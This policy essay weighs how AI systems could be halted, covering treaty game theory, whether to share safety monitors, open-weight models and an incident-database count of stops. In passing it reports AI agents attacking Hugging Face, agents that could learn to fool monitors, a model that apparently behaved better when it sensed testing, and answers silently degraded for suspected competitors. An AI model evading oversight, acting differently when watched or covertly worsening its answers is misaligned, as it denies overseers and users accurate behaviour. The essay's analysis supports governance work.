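### Why each side might cheat

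In July Axios compared the AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player gains by breaking a deal that would benefit both. Countries may be in the same position. In the table below, each country either holds back or races. The numbers are invented, higher is better, and the American result comes first in each pair.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
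| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by also holding back and 5 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. The same payoffs apply to China, so each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 each they would have got by holding back together.

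Detection can change this. Suppose that when one country catches the other cheating, it starts racing too, and both end up with 1. Let *p* be the chance of being caught. A cheat can then expect 5 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*, which is 5 − 4*p*. Holding back yields 3, so cheating is no longer the better choice once *p* reaches one half. Inspectors therefore need only a roughly even chance of catching a cheat before it has won.

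Sanctions further reduce the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. If a country caught cheating also suffers sanctions worth 4, a one-in-four chance is enough. But if AI speeds up AI research, a secret project could gain more before anyone noticed. If the value of undetected cheating rises from 5 to 9 and there are no sanctions, the necessary chance of detection rises to three in four.

The United States and China have few good ways to penalise each other for cheating. Few people would believe a threat to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country, and it would be terrifying if they did. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it has less left to withhold. It might do better to offer a reward, such as more chips for monitored uses, which China would lose if it cheated.

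The numbers also depend on how dangerous each government thinks the race is. If both believe that a race by either country risks a disaster, every result in which somebody races is worth less to them, say by 3. Cheating on a partner who holds back is then worth 2, less than the 3 from keeping the deal, so neither wants to cheat. But a country that holds back while the other races gets −3, and if both race they get −2 each, so a government that expects its rival to race will still race. Scher and colleagues seem to have this situation in mind. They call the race "lose-lose" and the gains from cheating illusory, but they still want inspections because each side may fear that the other sees things differently.

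Fear of the race could even justify stopping alone. If two hurried competitors are much more likely to cause a disaster than one, the loss from racing against another racer might be 5 instead of 3. The result when both race would then be −4, worse than the −3 from holding back alone.

At present, the first obstacle on the American side seems to be the president's own view of AI. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, and he thinks the United States is winning. A president with those views might value an open race at 4 instead of 1, and would then prefer it to a treaty worth 3, even if inspectors could catch every cheat. China would gain more from a freeze because it is behind, so Trump can easily dismiss its calls for cooperation.

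Either belief could change. Amodei's estimate of the American lead is already smaller than Trump's, and a smaller lead makes victory a worse bet. Subtracting the same 3 for danger lowers the value of the race from the 4 that Trump might give it to 1, so a treaty worth 3 looks attractive again. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described may therefore matter more than the hotline. If American and Chinese testers found the same alarming behaviour in their own countries' models, each government would have evidence of the danger that didn't come from its rival.

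## The design of the brake is published or licensed to all

Bessent expects American and Chinese testers to exchange their methods, but many of the best methods belong to companies that may not want to share them. A company that invents a good brake can publish the design, license it or keep it to itself. That choice affects who can build the brake, but it doesn't affect who is allowed to use it.

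The brake could be a lock inside a chip, a test that shows when a training run has become too dangerous, or software that pauses a misbehaving agent. OpenAI has publicly described a monitor for the coding agents it uses internally. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade nine AI companies, a second AI model reads each agent's full conversation, including its reasoning and tool use, and alerts the company to actions that may break company rules or go against what the user wanted. A company could connect such alerts to an automatic pause.

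### Four ways to release a design

The owner of such a monitor has roughly four options.

| Arrangement | Who can adopt the brake | Who can inspect it | Who can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free publication | Anyone with the skill and computing power | Anyone | Anyone who finds a weakness in the public design |
| Free licence with conditions | Anyone who accepts the conditions | Licence holders, and the public if the owner publishes the design | Anyone who obtains the design, since attackers will ignore the conditions |
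| Paid or selective licence | Customers the owner approves | Those customers, as far as their contracts allow | Insiders at several companies, and anyone who steals a copy |
| Secrecy | The owner | The owner's staff and invited evaluators | Insiders, thieves, and outsiders who learn by trial and error |

An inventor who patents a brake has to disclose how it works, so everyone can inspect the design, but only licence holders may use it. But much AI safety work is software and know-how that a company can keep secret, so restricting its use usually means restricting inspection as well.

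An inventor could use a free licence to impose some of the requirements a regulator might. The licence might let anyone use the monitor if they report its faults, share their improvements and keep it running on their most capable models. But a company unwilling to keep the monitor running can decline the licence and build a worse monitor, or use none.

### Why an inventor might give a brake away

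A safety method protects people only from the systems that use it. If Google had had a perfect monitor in July and kept it secret, the monitor would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked the company were OpenAI's.

Outsiders can also find faults that the inventor missed. The philosopher Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argues that developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get more objective feedback on capability. Users notice a weak chatbot the same day, for example, but a weak brake may look fine until someone needs it. Bostrom adds that outsiders may be more inclined than a company's own staff to work on safety, since the benefits go to everyone.

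An open design also lets rivals adopt a brake without trusting its owner. A Chinese laboratory would be reckless to install a closed American program that reads its agents' reasoning and can halt them. If the program were open, the laboratory could read the code, build its own copy and run it on its own servers. Being able to inspect the code would matter even in a joint project, because a partner could hide a backdoor in infrastructure that the two sides build together, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

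Adopters of an open tool don't depend on its owner's goodwill. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, argues that developers who control their own safety tools are less exposed to unexpected model updates. They are also less exposed to government orders. For example, a company whose monitor ran on Fable 5 would have lost the monitor for 18 days in June.

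A brake still costs money to run, even if its design is free. A monitor that reads everything an agent writes uses computing power and may slow the agent down. Bostrom gives the extreme example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. In a close race, a company that accepted such a handicap when its rivals did not could lose its lead.

### Bostrom on sharing safety but not capabilities

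When Bostrom wrote, Google, Facebook and others regularly presented their latest AI research at conferences. He asked which kinds of openness would help the world in the long run, and considered openness about source code, scientific ideas, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately.

He is most worried about sharing code and scientific ideas. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front. Suppose a new system is finished except for its controls, which need another six months of work. A developer with a one-year lead can do that work and still release first, but one with a two-month lead has to skip it or fall behind. Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate controls.

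Bostrom writes that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it does not reveal too much else. He also welcomes openness about a developer's goals, because competitors who expect to share in the benefits of a rival's success have less reason to rush. He is less sure about openness on capabilities, which would help governments and the public prepare but might also speed up the race.

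Amodei estimates that the race has since become close anyway, so none of the leading American companies could spend six months on controls without losing its place. Bostrom's distinction is therefore more useful for a brake, because a shared safety technique might shorten the six months for everyone. The proviso is hard to meet because a safety technique can reveal quite a lot.

### Why an inventor might keep it

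Some safety methods also make models more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers developed it to make models behave as people intend, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. A monitor that keeps agents on task could have the same effect, because customers will pay for reliable agents. Bucknall and colleagues note that a leading country may refuse to cooperate on safety because its rival might gain more from it.

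Publishing a mechanism can also help people defeat it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes alignment practices, which a company can usually describe without exposing particular weaknesses, from specific safeguards such as classifiers and internal monitoring. An attacker with a copy of a classifier can privately test a million disguised requests against it, then use one that works.

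The attacker may be the AI itself. A published description of their own monitor would presumably have helped the agents that broke into Hugging Face to learn how to fool a scorer. Published descriptions can also end up in the training data for later models. If every company installed the same monitor, an agent that learned to fool one copy could fool them all. Bostrom similarly argues that AI systems built from shared code may all contain the same flaw.

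A third worry is that a rival may race harder if the brake makes its training runs safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each large run has a 2% chance of ending in disaster, and that a shared brake cuts this to 1%. If the rival then makes three runs instead of one, the total risk rises from 2% to about 3%. In this example, sharing the brake reduces the total risk only if the rival makes fewer than about twice as many runs.

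This worry is probably the weakest of the three. Chips and money already limit how many large runs a company can make, so a better brake is unlikely to triple that number. But it could lead companies to shorten safety delays, such as Anthropic's postponement of pretraining until January, which would be a mistake if the brake is worse than it looks.

### Public designs and secret keys

Cryptographers have long separated a mechanism from the secret that operates it. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the machine, as long as the key remains secret. Modern encryption follows this rule. The standard methods are public, and researchers have spent decades trying to break them.

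The same idea could apply to an order to stop a model:

1. Whoever holds the stop authority generates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key.
2. The holder publishes the public key, and developers build it into the software that runs their models.
3. To order a stop, the holder writes a message naming the model and the time, and signs it with the private key.
4. Each server checks the signature against the public key and halts the model if they match.

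Everyone can inspect this design, but forging an order requires the private key. Each order includes the time so that nobody can record it and send it again later. If someone steals the key, the holder can replace it without redesigning the system. Chip operating licences could work in much the same way, with a signed renewal instead of a signed stop order.

The method proves that an order is genuine, but a developer that controls its own servers can delete the check. It also does not detect danger. Secrecy is hardest to give up in detection, because a monitor has no key that its owner can replace after a leak. Its weaknesses are spread through the way it processes text, and fixing them may require retraining it.

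The public parts of a brake could include the format of orders, the code that halts the model, the rules on who must sign, and the procedure for confirming a stop. The private keys should stay secret, and for now, so should the exact workings of monitors and any surprise tests of the model. Consistent with this, Bucknall and colleagues judge shared protocols and verification methods to be especially suitable for cooperation between rivals.

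A company can still publish evidence about the parts it hides. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure and draws a comparison with medicine, where drug companies publish their trial protocols and data on harmful side effects but not how to synthesise the drug. A company could likewise publish how many staged escapes its monitor faced, how many it missed, and how often it paused harmless work, none of which would help an attacker much.

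### Seat belts, air brakes and nuclear locks

People who want companies to share safety technology often cite Volvo. OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, gives the usual version of the story in its blog post *Autonomous Driving's Seat Belt Moment*. Volvo introduced Nils Bohlin's three-point belt in 1959 after hundreds of experiments, patented it, and then let competitors use the patent although it could have charged them heavily.

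The seat belt story is stronger evidence that a company can afford to share a safety design than that sharing it is enough to get it widely used. The United States did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, and no state required adults to wear them until New York did in 1984.

A belt is also a separate part that any carmaker can bolt in. OpenMined points out that a self-driving car's safe behaviour is spread through its whole AI model, so a manufacturer that wanted to share it would have to hand over the model. The same is true of a chatbot's trained refusal to help with weapons. The analogy works best for brakes that are separate from the model, such as an outside monitor or a signed stop order.

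George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869 and made a fortune selling brakes to railways. In his later design, air pressure held the brakes off, so a burst hose stopped the train. Many American freight trains still relied on brakemen who climbed along the roofs of moving cars to turn hand brakes, and many brakemen fell. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required interstate trains to have enough power brakes for the engineer to control the speed without the brakemen's help. Regulators later extended the deadline from 1898 to 1900.

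The Act specified a result and left railways free to choose a supplier. Westinghouse did not have to give away its design, and competitors sold their own brakes. The AI Kill Switch Act would similarly require companies to be able to stop a model but would not specify how. A legal requirement also makes all competitors bear the running costs at once, whereas free publication lets some avoid those costs by not using the brake.

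But Congress acted more than twenty years after the first patent, when engineers knew that the brakes worked and an inspector could test one on a hill. Nobody has an equally good test for an AI monitor, and OpenAI's Astra may have behaved better when it detected that it was being tested. Railways also exchanged freight cars, so each had a direct reason to want compatible brakes on the others' cars, while OpenAI has no such reason to care what Google installs.

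The closest precedent for sharing a brake design with an enemy is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues report that the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. It did not share the codes to its own locks. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons.

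Later locks were harder to share. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including its failures. Ding found that sharing complex safety technology requires close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. After 2001, American officials considered giving the locks to Pakistan but decided against it, partly for legal reasons. Pakistani officials worried that American hardware might contain a hidden kill switch.

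An AI brake would probably meet the same suspicion, which is a good reason to share designs that the recipient can build alone. The analogy with nuclear locks fails on motive, however, because every government has a selfish reason to want a lock that keeps its weapons under its own control. A company has much less reason to want a brake that stops its best product, even when the design is free.

### What companies publish and what they hold back

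Bostrom expected safety work to be fairly open whatever happened to the rest of AI research. The best available count partly supports him. The Future of Life Institute extended a list by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman of company publications on technical safety that are relevant to extreme risks:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
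| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The institute found nothing that qualified from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. If the three largest publishers kept up their pace for the rest of 2026, Anthropic would roughly match its 2025 total, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI would exceed theirs. So the count doesn't show that companies in general are publishing less.

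*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) looks less favourable to Anthropic. It used an AI model to sort the titles of 86 Anthropic blog posts, 59 OpenAI blog posts and 233 DeepMind papers, and found that the share about safety had fallen steadily at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Anthropic could publish more safety research while its product announcements grew faster. Counting blog posts is also a poor way to measure research, as the paper notes.

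Neither count covers research that companies keep internal. The main evidence on that is testimony, which the 2025 essay *On closed-door AI safety research* collects from public comments and conversations with current and former staff. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote that most of its safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao of OpenAI, answering a related question, said that most of its research on extinction-level risks is published. Both may be right, because French-Owen was mostly describing everyday work on hate speech, self-harm and similar abuse. Steven Adler, another former employee, had met resistance when his research drew attention to extinction-level risks.

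The essay cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two Anthropic researchers told its author that staff there are largely free to publish but weigh the effort, the commercial cost and the danger of misuse.

Companies probably leave much of their safety work unpublished for innocent reasons. Writing a good paper takes weeks, and an engineer who has made a monitor slightly more reliable may not think the result is worth the effort. But a company can also gain from being the only safe supplier, or from hiding a safety method it finds too expensive to use. The essay cites a 2025 study of self-driving cars in which people from the industry described crash data as a competitive advantage. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* adds that if companies must publish what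 they find, some may look less closely.

When these companies withhold work, other researchers lose a source they rely on heavily. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared papers on generative AI published between 2020 and March 2025. The companies it studied wrote 1,527 papers, averaging 78 citations each, while the universities wrote 3,578, averaging 22. Most of the research on testing covered models before deployment, so it is of limited help to someone who has to stop an agent that is already running.

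Companies have released some useful safety research and tools since 2025. Google DeepMind published a long account of its technical approach to safety in April of that year. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published findings, and Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to probe other models for bad behaviour. Outsiders still get little access to the strongest systems. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic usually gives outside safety researchers $1,000 in credits for its standard models and reserves deeper access for very few testing partners.

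### Sharing inside a club

The largest American companies increasingly share with one another rather than with everyone. Their main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 the same four signed an agreement to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that very few details of how the agreement works are public, and the published summary does not clearly cover methods of control.

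Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies use the forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models through distillation. This use protects the members' business as well as the public.

Cooperation widened in September 2026. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* (2026) describes talks on a binding agreement that would let each company test the other's commercial models but not keep the data. The three companies also plan a standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according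 to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Members of a club can share details that would be dangerous to publish, provided antitrust law allows it, so a club is a sensible place to share the inner workings of monitors. But a startup, a university or a Chinese laboratory outside the club may be unable to adopt or inspect what the members share, and the members can set standards that suit themselves.

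Independent evaluators could tell everyone else whether the hidden parts work, but the companies have tried to limit what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators independence in September but still wanted strict editorial control over the evaluators' reports as late as October 5. Anthropic says this does not describe all its discussions. It says evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones.

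Evaluators can soften a report even when the developer cooperates with them. METR and Redwood Research told Reuters that they had adjusted the tone and emphasis of their Hugging Face investigation after feedback from OpenAI. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, but that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting evaluators had influenced their choices. OpenAI says it redacts only confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Every company that keeps part of its brake secret should at least allow the same disclosure, so that readers know when something is missing.

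## No one holds a central brake: the case from open-weight models

If the foreign users who lost access to Fable 5 in June had been running an open-weight model on their own computers, neither the Commerce Department nor the developer could have taken it away. Whoever can switch off a model has power over everyone who relies on it, and some people would rather nobody had that power.

### Concentration as the main danger

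Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is the best-known of them. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said he was "more worried about centralization than I am about any of the specific risks" that others discuss. He thinks one way to get checks and balances is to "put the technology in everybody's hands". In an essay published the same day, August 10, he called it "inherently problematic" to think that only an extreme concentration of power can make AI safe, according to Griffin and Wagner's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*.

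Anthropic had a policy that could silently worsen its product's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system, but reversed it after researchers objected. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, is less bothered by the policy than by the fact that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make". He fears a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies decide who may do advanced research. He proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic money, its own large computers and access to the best models, though he admits it could not match the budgets of the biggest laboratories.

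Both men reject a single gatekeeper for everyone, but neither opposes every kind of brake. Konwinski accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons, and Zuckerberg has given Meta's independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models.

### The July letter

On July 16 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model that competed with Fable 5 on some coding tests and cost less than a third as much per word of output. The White House was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, argued against a ban. *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he responded to the fear of hidden Chinese backdoors by saying that companies can download these models and add their own guardrails.

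Huang then used his first post on X to share an open letter signed by 25 companies, according to Fortune (2026). Willison (2026) records in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft organised the letter and that it had 235 signatories by early August. Amazon, Google and Meta signed, and OpenAI did so a little later, but Anthropic did not.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights increase competition and let customers keep control of their data without depending on one supplier. It also defends open weights on safety grounds. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and relying on a few of them creates "a small number of single points of failure". With open models, many more people can look for flaws and build safeguards.

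The letter's signatories concede that developers can't control model weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions but don't discuss emergency stops, so a company could sign the letter and still want a brake.

Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Huang told Axios that more use of AI means selling "a lot more NVIDIA computers". Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agrees with Zuckerberg that open AI is important, but warns that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's models (Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). His concern is reasonable because someone who downloads a model can keep it permanently but still depends on a rich company to train the next one.

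### Why nobody can recall a released model

Kimi K3's weights are 2.8 trillion numbers, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At four bits each, they would take up about 1.4 terabytes and fit on a portable hard drive. A copy can run without contacting Moonshot, and Moonshot has no list of the copies. If Moonshot deleted its download page, everyone who already had the file would still have it.

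The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, lists what a developer permanently gives up when it releases a model's weights: monitoring for misuse, fixing safeguards as people find holes in them, banning users, and withdrawing the model. A developer can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often train the refusals away. They may not even need to, since when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers just asked again a few times.

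Running a model takes much more equipment than storing it. Kimi K3 would need at least one large server full of AI chips, which few criminals own. This leaves three places where someone could partly stop its use.

| Partial stop | What it would reach | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting services remove the model | Customers who rent it from a cloud company | Private copies, and hosts in countries that don't take part |
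| Large computing clusters refuse to run it | The biggest models, and operations with thousands of agents | Smaller models, and clusters whose owners want to run it |
| Banks, laboratories' suppliers and others block particular uses | The harmful act, whichever model helped with it | Harm that needs none of their services |

Hosting companies could probably stop a lot of the ordinary use of open-weight models. Vercel runs a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* reports that open-weight models' share of that service's traffic rose from 7% at the end of 2025 to more than 71% in September 2026, though this covers only one company. A stop by hosts would mostly affect law-abiding customers, because an attacker with a private copy could keep using it.

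Clusters are a better target for the largest models, and a chip operating licence could in principle reach private clusters too. Just Security calls the supply of chips and cloud computing a chokepoint that governments "can actually grip". But this control weakens as smaller models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics chip match frontier performance within a year. After that, an order to large clusters would no longer keep a given ability out of reach.

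Ben Brooks, a former head of public policy at the open-model company Stability AI, prefers the third approach. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), he points out that banks can block payments, security companies can fix software flaws, and sellers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA can control the ingredients of weapons. A DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order without knowing which model designed the sequence. An attack carried out entirely on computers offers fewer such chances to intervene.

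### What else becomes impossible to withdraw

Dario Amodei answered the letter for Anthropic three days after it appeared. He agreed with much of it and denied ever wanting a ban on open weights. He thinks banning American businesses from using them would be useless against terrorists, whom the ban probably wouldn't cover. But he doubts that wide access always favours defenders. A capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with easily available materials, while producing and distributing a defence could take years. If testers found that ability in a closed model, its developer could withdraw it the same evening, but an open model could not be withdrawn.

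A brake on closed models may also push people towards open ones. Hugging Face had a good reason to switch to GLM-5.2 in July, but someone planning a crime could make the same switch. GLM-5.2 was also cheaper on tasks that both models solved every time, costing AISI $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. A government that stopped only closed models would move some users from monitored systems to unmonitored ones. The Kill Switch Act might have this effect, since it could leave downloaded copies running.

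Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replies that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety nonprofit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated. He notes in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

A recent experiment supports Papadatos's position. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, the fix can appear in the browser's public code before users receive the update. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers could ship updates faster and use the same model to test them. A small hospital with old software has no comparable option. Open models probably help defenders, but mainly those with engineers.

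Brooks would restrict open models only on confident evidence of serious harm. In 2025 he wrote, reasonably, that even the best models gave bad actors negligible advantages. That claim is harder to defend for hacking after April 2026, when AISI saw some of the largest jumps in ability since it began testing. His argument for controls elsewhere doesn't depend on that claim, and it matters more as open models improve.

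### How far open models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest measurement, from December 3, 2026, of how many days open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

Open models seem further behind at hacking. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open model in October, matched the scores of closed models from six or seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months, using different tests and slightly older models.

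These figures depend heavily on how catching up is defined and which tests are used. In May, Epoch AI estimated an average gap of four months in general ability. It counted an open model as having caught up with an earlier closed one unless the closed model was clearly better, allowing for statistical error. The gap grew to six months when it required the open model to score higher. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. All of these estimates leave out the stronger models that closed laboratories have not released.

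The gap matters because it limits how long a stop can keep an ability away from the public. Suppose a company releases a closed model on January 1, and an equally capable open one will follow on July 1. A government that stops the closed model on February 1 delays public access by five months at most. If the gap is three months instead of six, the delay is at most two. Once the open model is out, the order mainly hurts the company and its customers, because anyone can download a substitute.

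For some abilities, the June order could have gained even less time. GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on a test of finding known security flaws about two months after Fable 5's release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), though it still trailed at building attacks. Even two months can help if defenders use them. AISI describes the gap as time to prepare, when people with the best closed models can repair software before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards.

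A brake on training could backfire if only American companies stopped. Open-weight developers could catch up, and the most capable model in the world could then be one that nobody can recall. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* attributes much of the Chinese laboratories' success to a similar gap, in which they keep improving their models during the months that American companies spend on testing before release. Zuckerberg warns that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models race ahead.

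The gap might not close as neatly as that, because some open developers train their models on closed models' answers, a method called distillation, and would have fewer new answers to copy. They also need chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that new limits on rented computing power and defences against distillation could together widen the gap to about nine months. If that estimate is right, controlling chips would make a brake on closed models considerably more useful.

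### Testing first, then releasing in stages

The last chance to stop an open-weight model is just before its release. Amodei therefore wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks. He thinks the tests would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to them for biological weapons. Brooks would accept outside evaluations if necessary, with the developer recording its reasons for going ahead. Just Security would let a regulator pause a release. A pause avoids the objection that a shutdown requirement like the one in S.B. 1047 would discourage open developers.

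The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews have so far left out open models. This seems backwards, since a mistake about a closed model is much easier to correct than one about an open model. Testers should remove an open model's refusals and try training it further before they judge it safe, because some users will do the same.

Two Chinese companies have recently released models in stages. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 through its own service and planned to publish the weights by July 27. In the meantime, British and American government testers found that it performed well below the newest closed models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In August, Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners and published the weights after two weeks of evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Developers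 can still withdraw a model before they publish its weights, but two weeks is short compared with the two months OpenAI needed to understand its own agents.

Sam Altman is trying to combine openness with an emergency brake. OpenAI signed the July letter, and he says its researchers also helped shape the employees' "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that he has talked with the White House about building tools to pace AI development and wants the government, rather than any one company, to control them and make the decisions.

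The two aims are compatible if the brake acts on models still in training or testing, and if open models stay some distance behind. OpenAI has kept to the second condition with its own open model. Brooks notes that the company approved GPT-OSS in 2025 partly because it was weaker than GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later. He objects that this practice leaves everyone renting the best models from a few companies, and a government brake would add another gatekeeper. Those drawbacks may be acceptable for the few most advanced models. But Altman's plan also depends on Moonshot and Z.ai staying behind, and an American brake would not bind them.

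## What existing laws allow, and how often harmful AI is stopped

Moonshot and Z.ai are already subject to Chinese rules that let regulators suspend an AI service. The European Union, South Korea and Vietnam also have laws that allow AI systems to be stopped. Whether the world needs more such laws depends partly on why harmful AI systems keep running. New laws could help if no one has the legal right to order a stop, but if no one is able to carry out the order, they will achieve little until someone builds a way to do it.

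### How Perez counted stops

Perez looked for an answer in the AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit runs on the model of aviation safety registries. It collects public reports of harm or near harm involving AI, and in May 2026 it held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop his questions and gave the other 1,400 to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Each model read the reports without seeing the other's answers.

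The models first classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm. Perez dropped the 187 incidents in which it was incidental, leaving 1,213. For each of these, the models recorded what, if anything, stopped the system and whether it could have been stopped. Where their answers differed, Perez decided some cases himself and settled the rest with rules he had fixed in advance. As a last resort, he chose the answer that weakened his own argument.

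In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Perez's definition of a stop excludes apologies, later patches, lawsuits and withdrawals after the harm was over. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop. He does count Uber's decision to suspend its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. The reason for treating these two cases differently is unclear, and a looser definition would lower the 80% figure.

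Companies made 110 of the 241 stops and public bodies made 99. Private organisations made 76 of the company stops, usually by withdrawing their own product, as Microsoft did within a day when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages. Platforms and cloud providers made the other 34 by cutting off systems. Among public bodies, government agencies made 58 stops and courts made 41. The remaining 32 stops came from a technical cut-off inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch.

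### Whether the right or the ability was missing

Perez also asked what it would have taken to stop the other 972. He found that a stop was possible in principle in every case. In 340 cases a stop was available but no one used it. In 506 no one had the legal authority to require a stop, and in the remaining 126 the technology was missing.

He uses COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, as his example of a system that no institution had the job of suspending. American courts used it for years in bail and sentencing decisions, despite documented inaccuracy and racial skew.

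Overall, then, the right was missing four times as often as the ability. But the pattern reverses for the kinds of system and harm that worry people most about frontier AI:

| | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
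| System that isn't an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System that assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The first four rows and the last three sort the same 632 incidents in two different ways.

Most of the agents in this table are unlike the ones that attacked Hugging Face. The 30 agents that lacked a technical brake include 15 vehicles, 8 robots and only 6 software agents. Chatbots were involved in 18 of the 51 physical harms without a technical brake, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice. Six software agents are too few to show what a frontier laboratory's agents usually lack.

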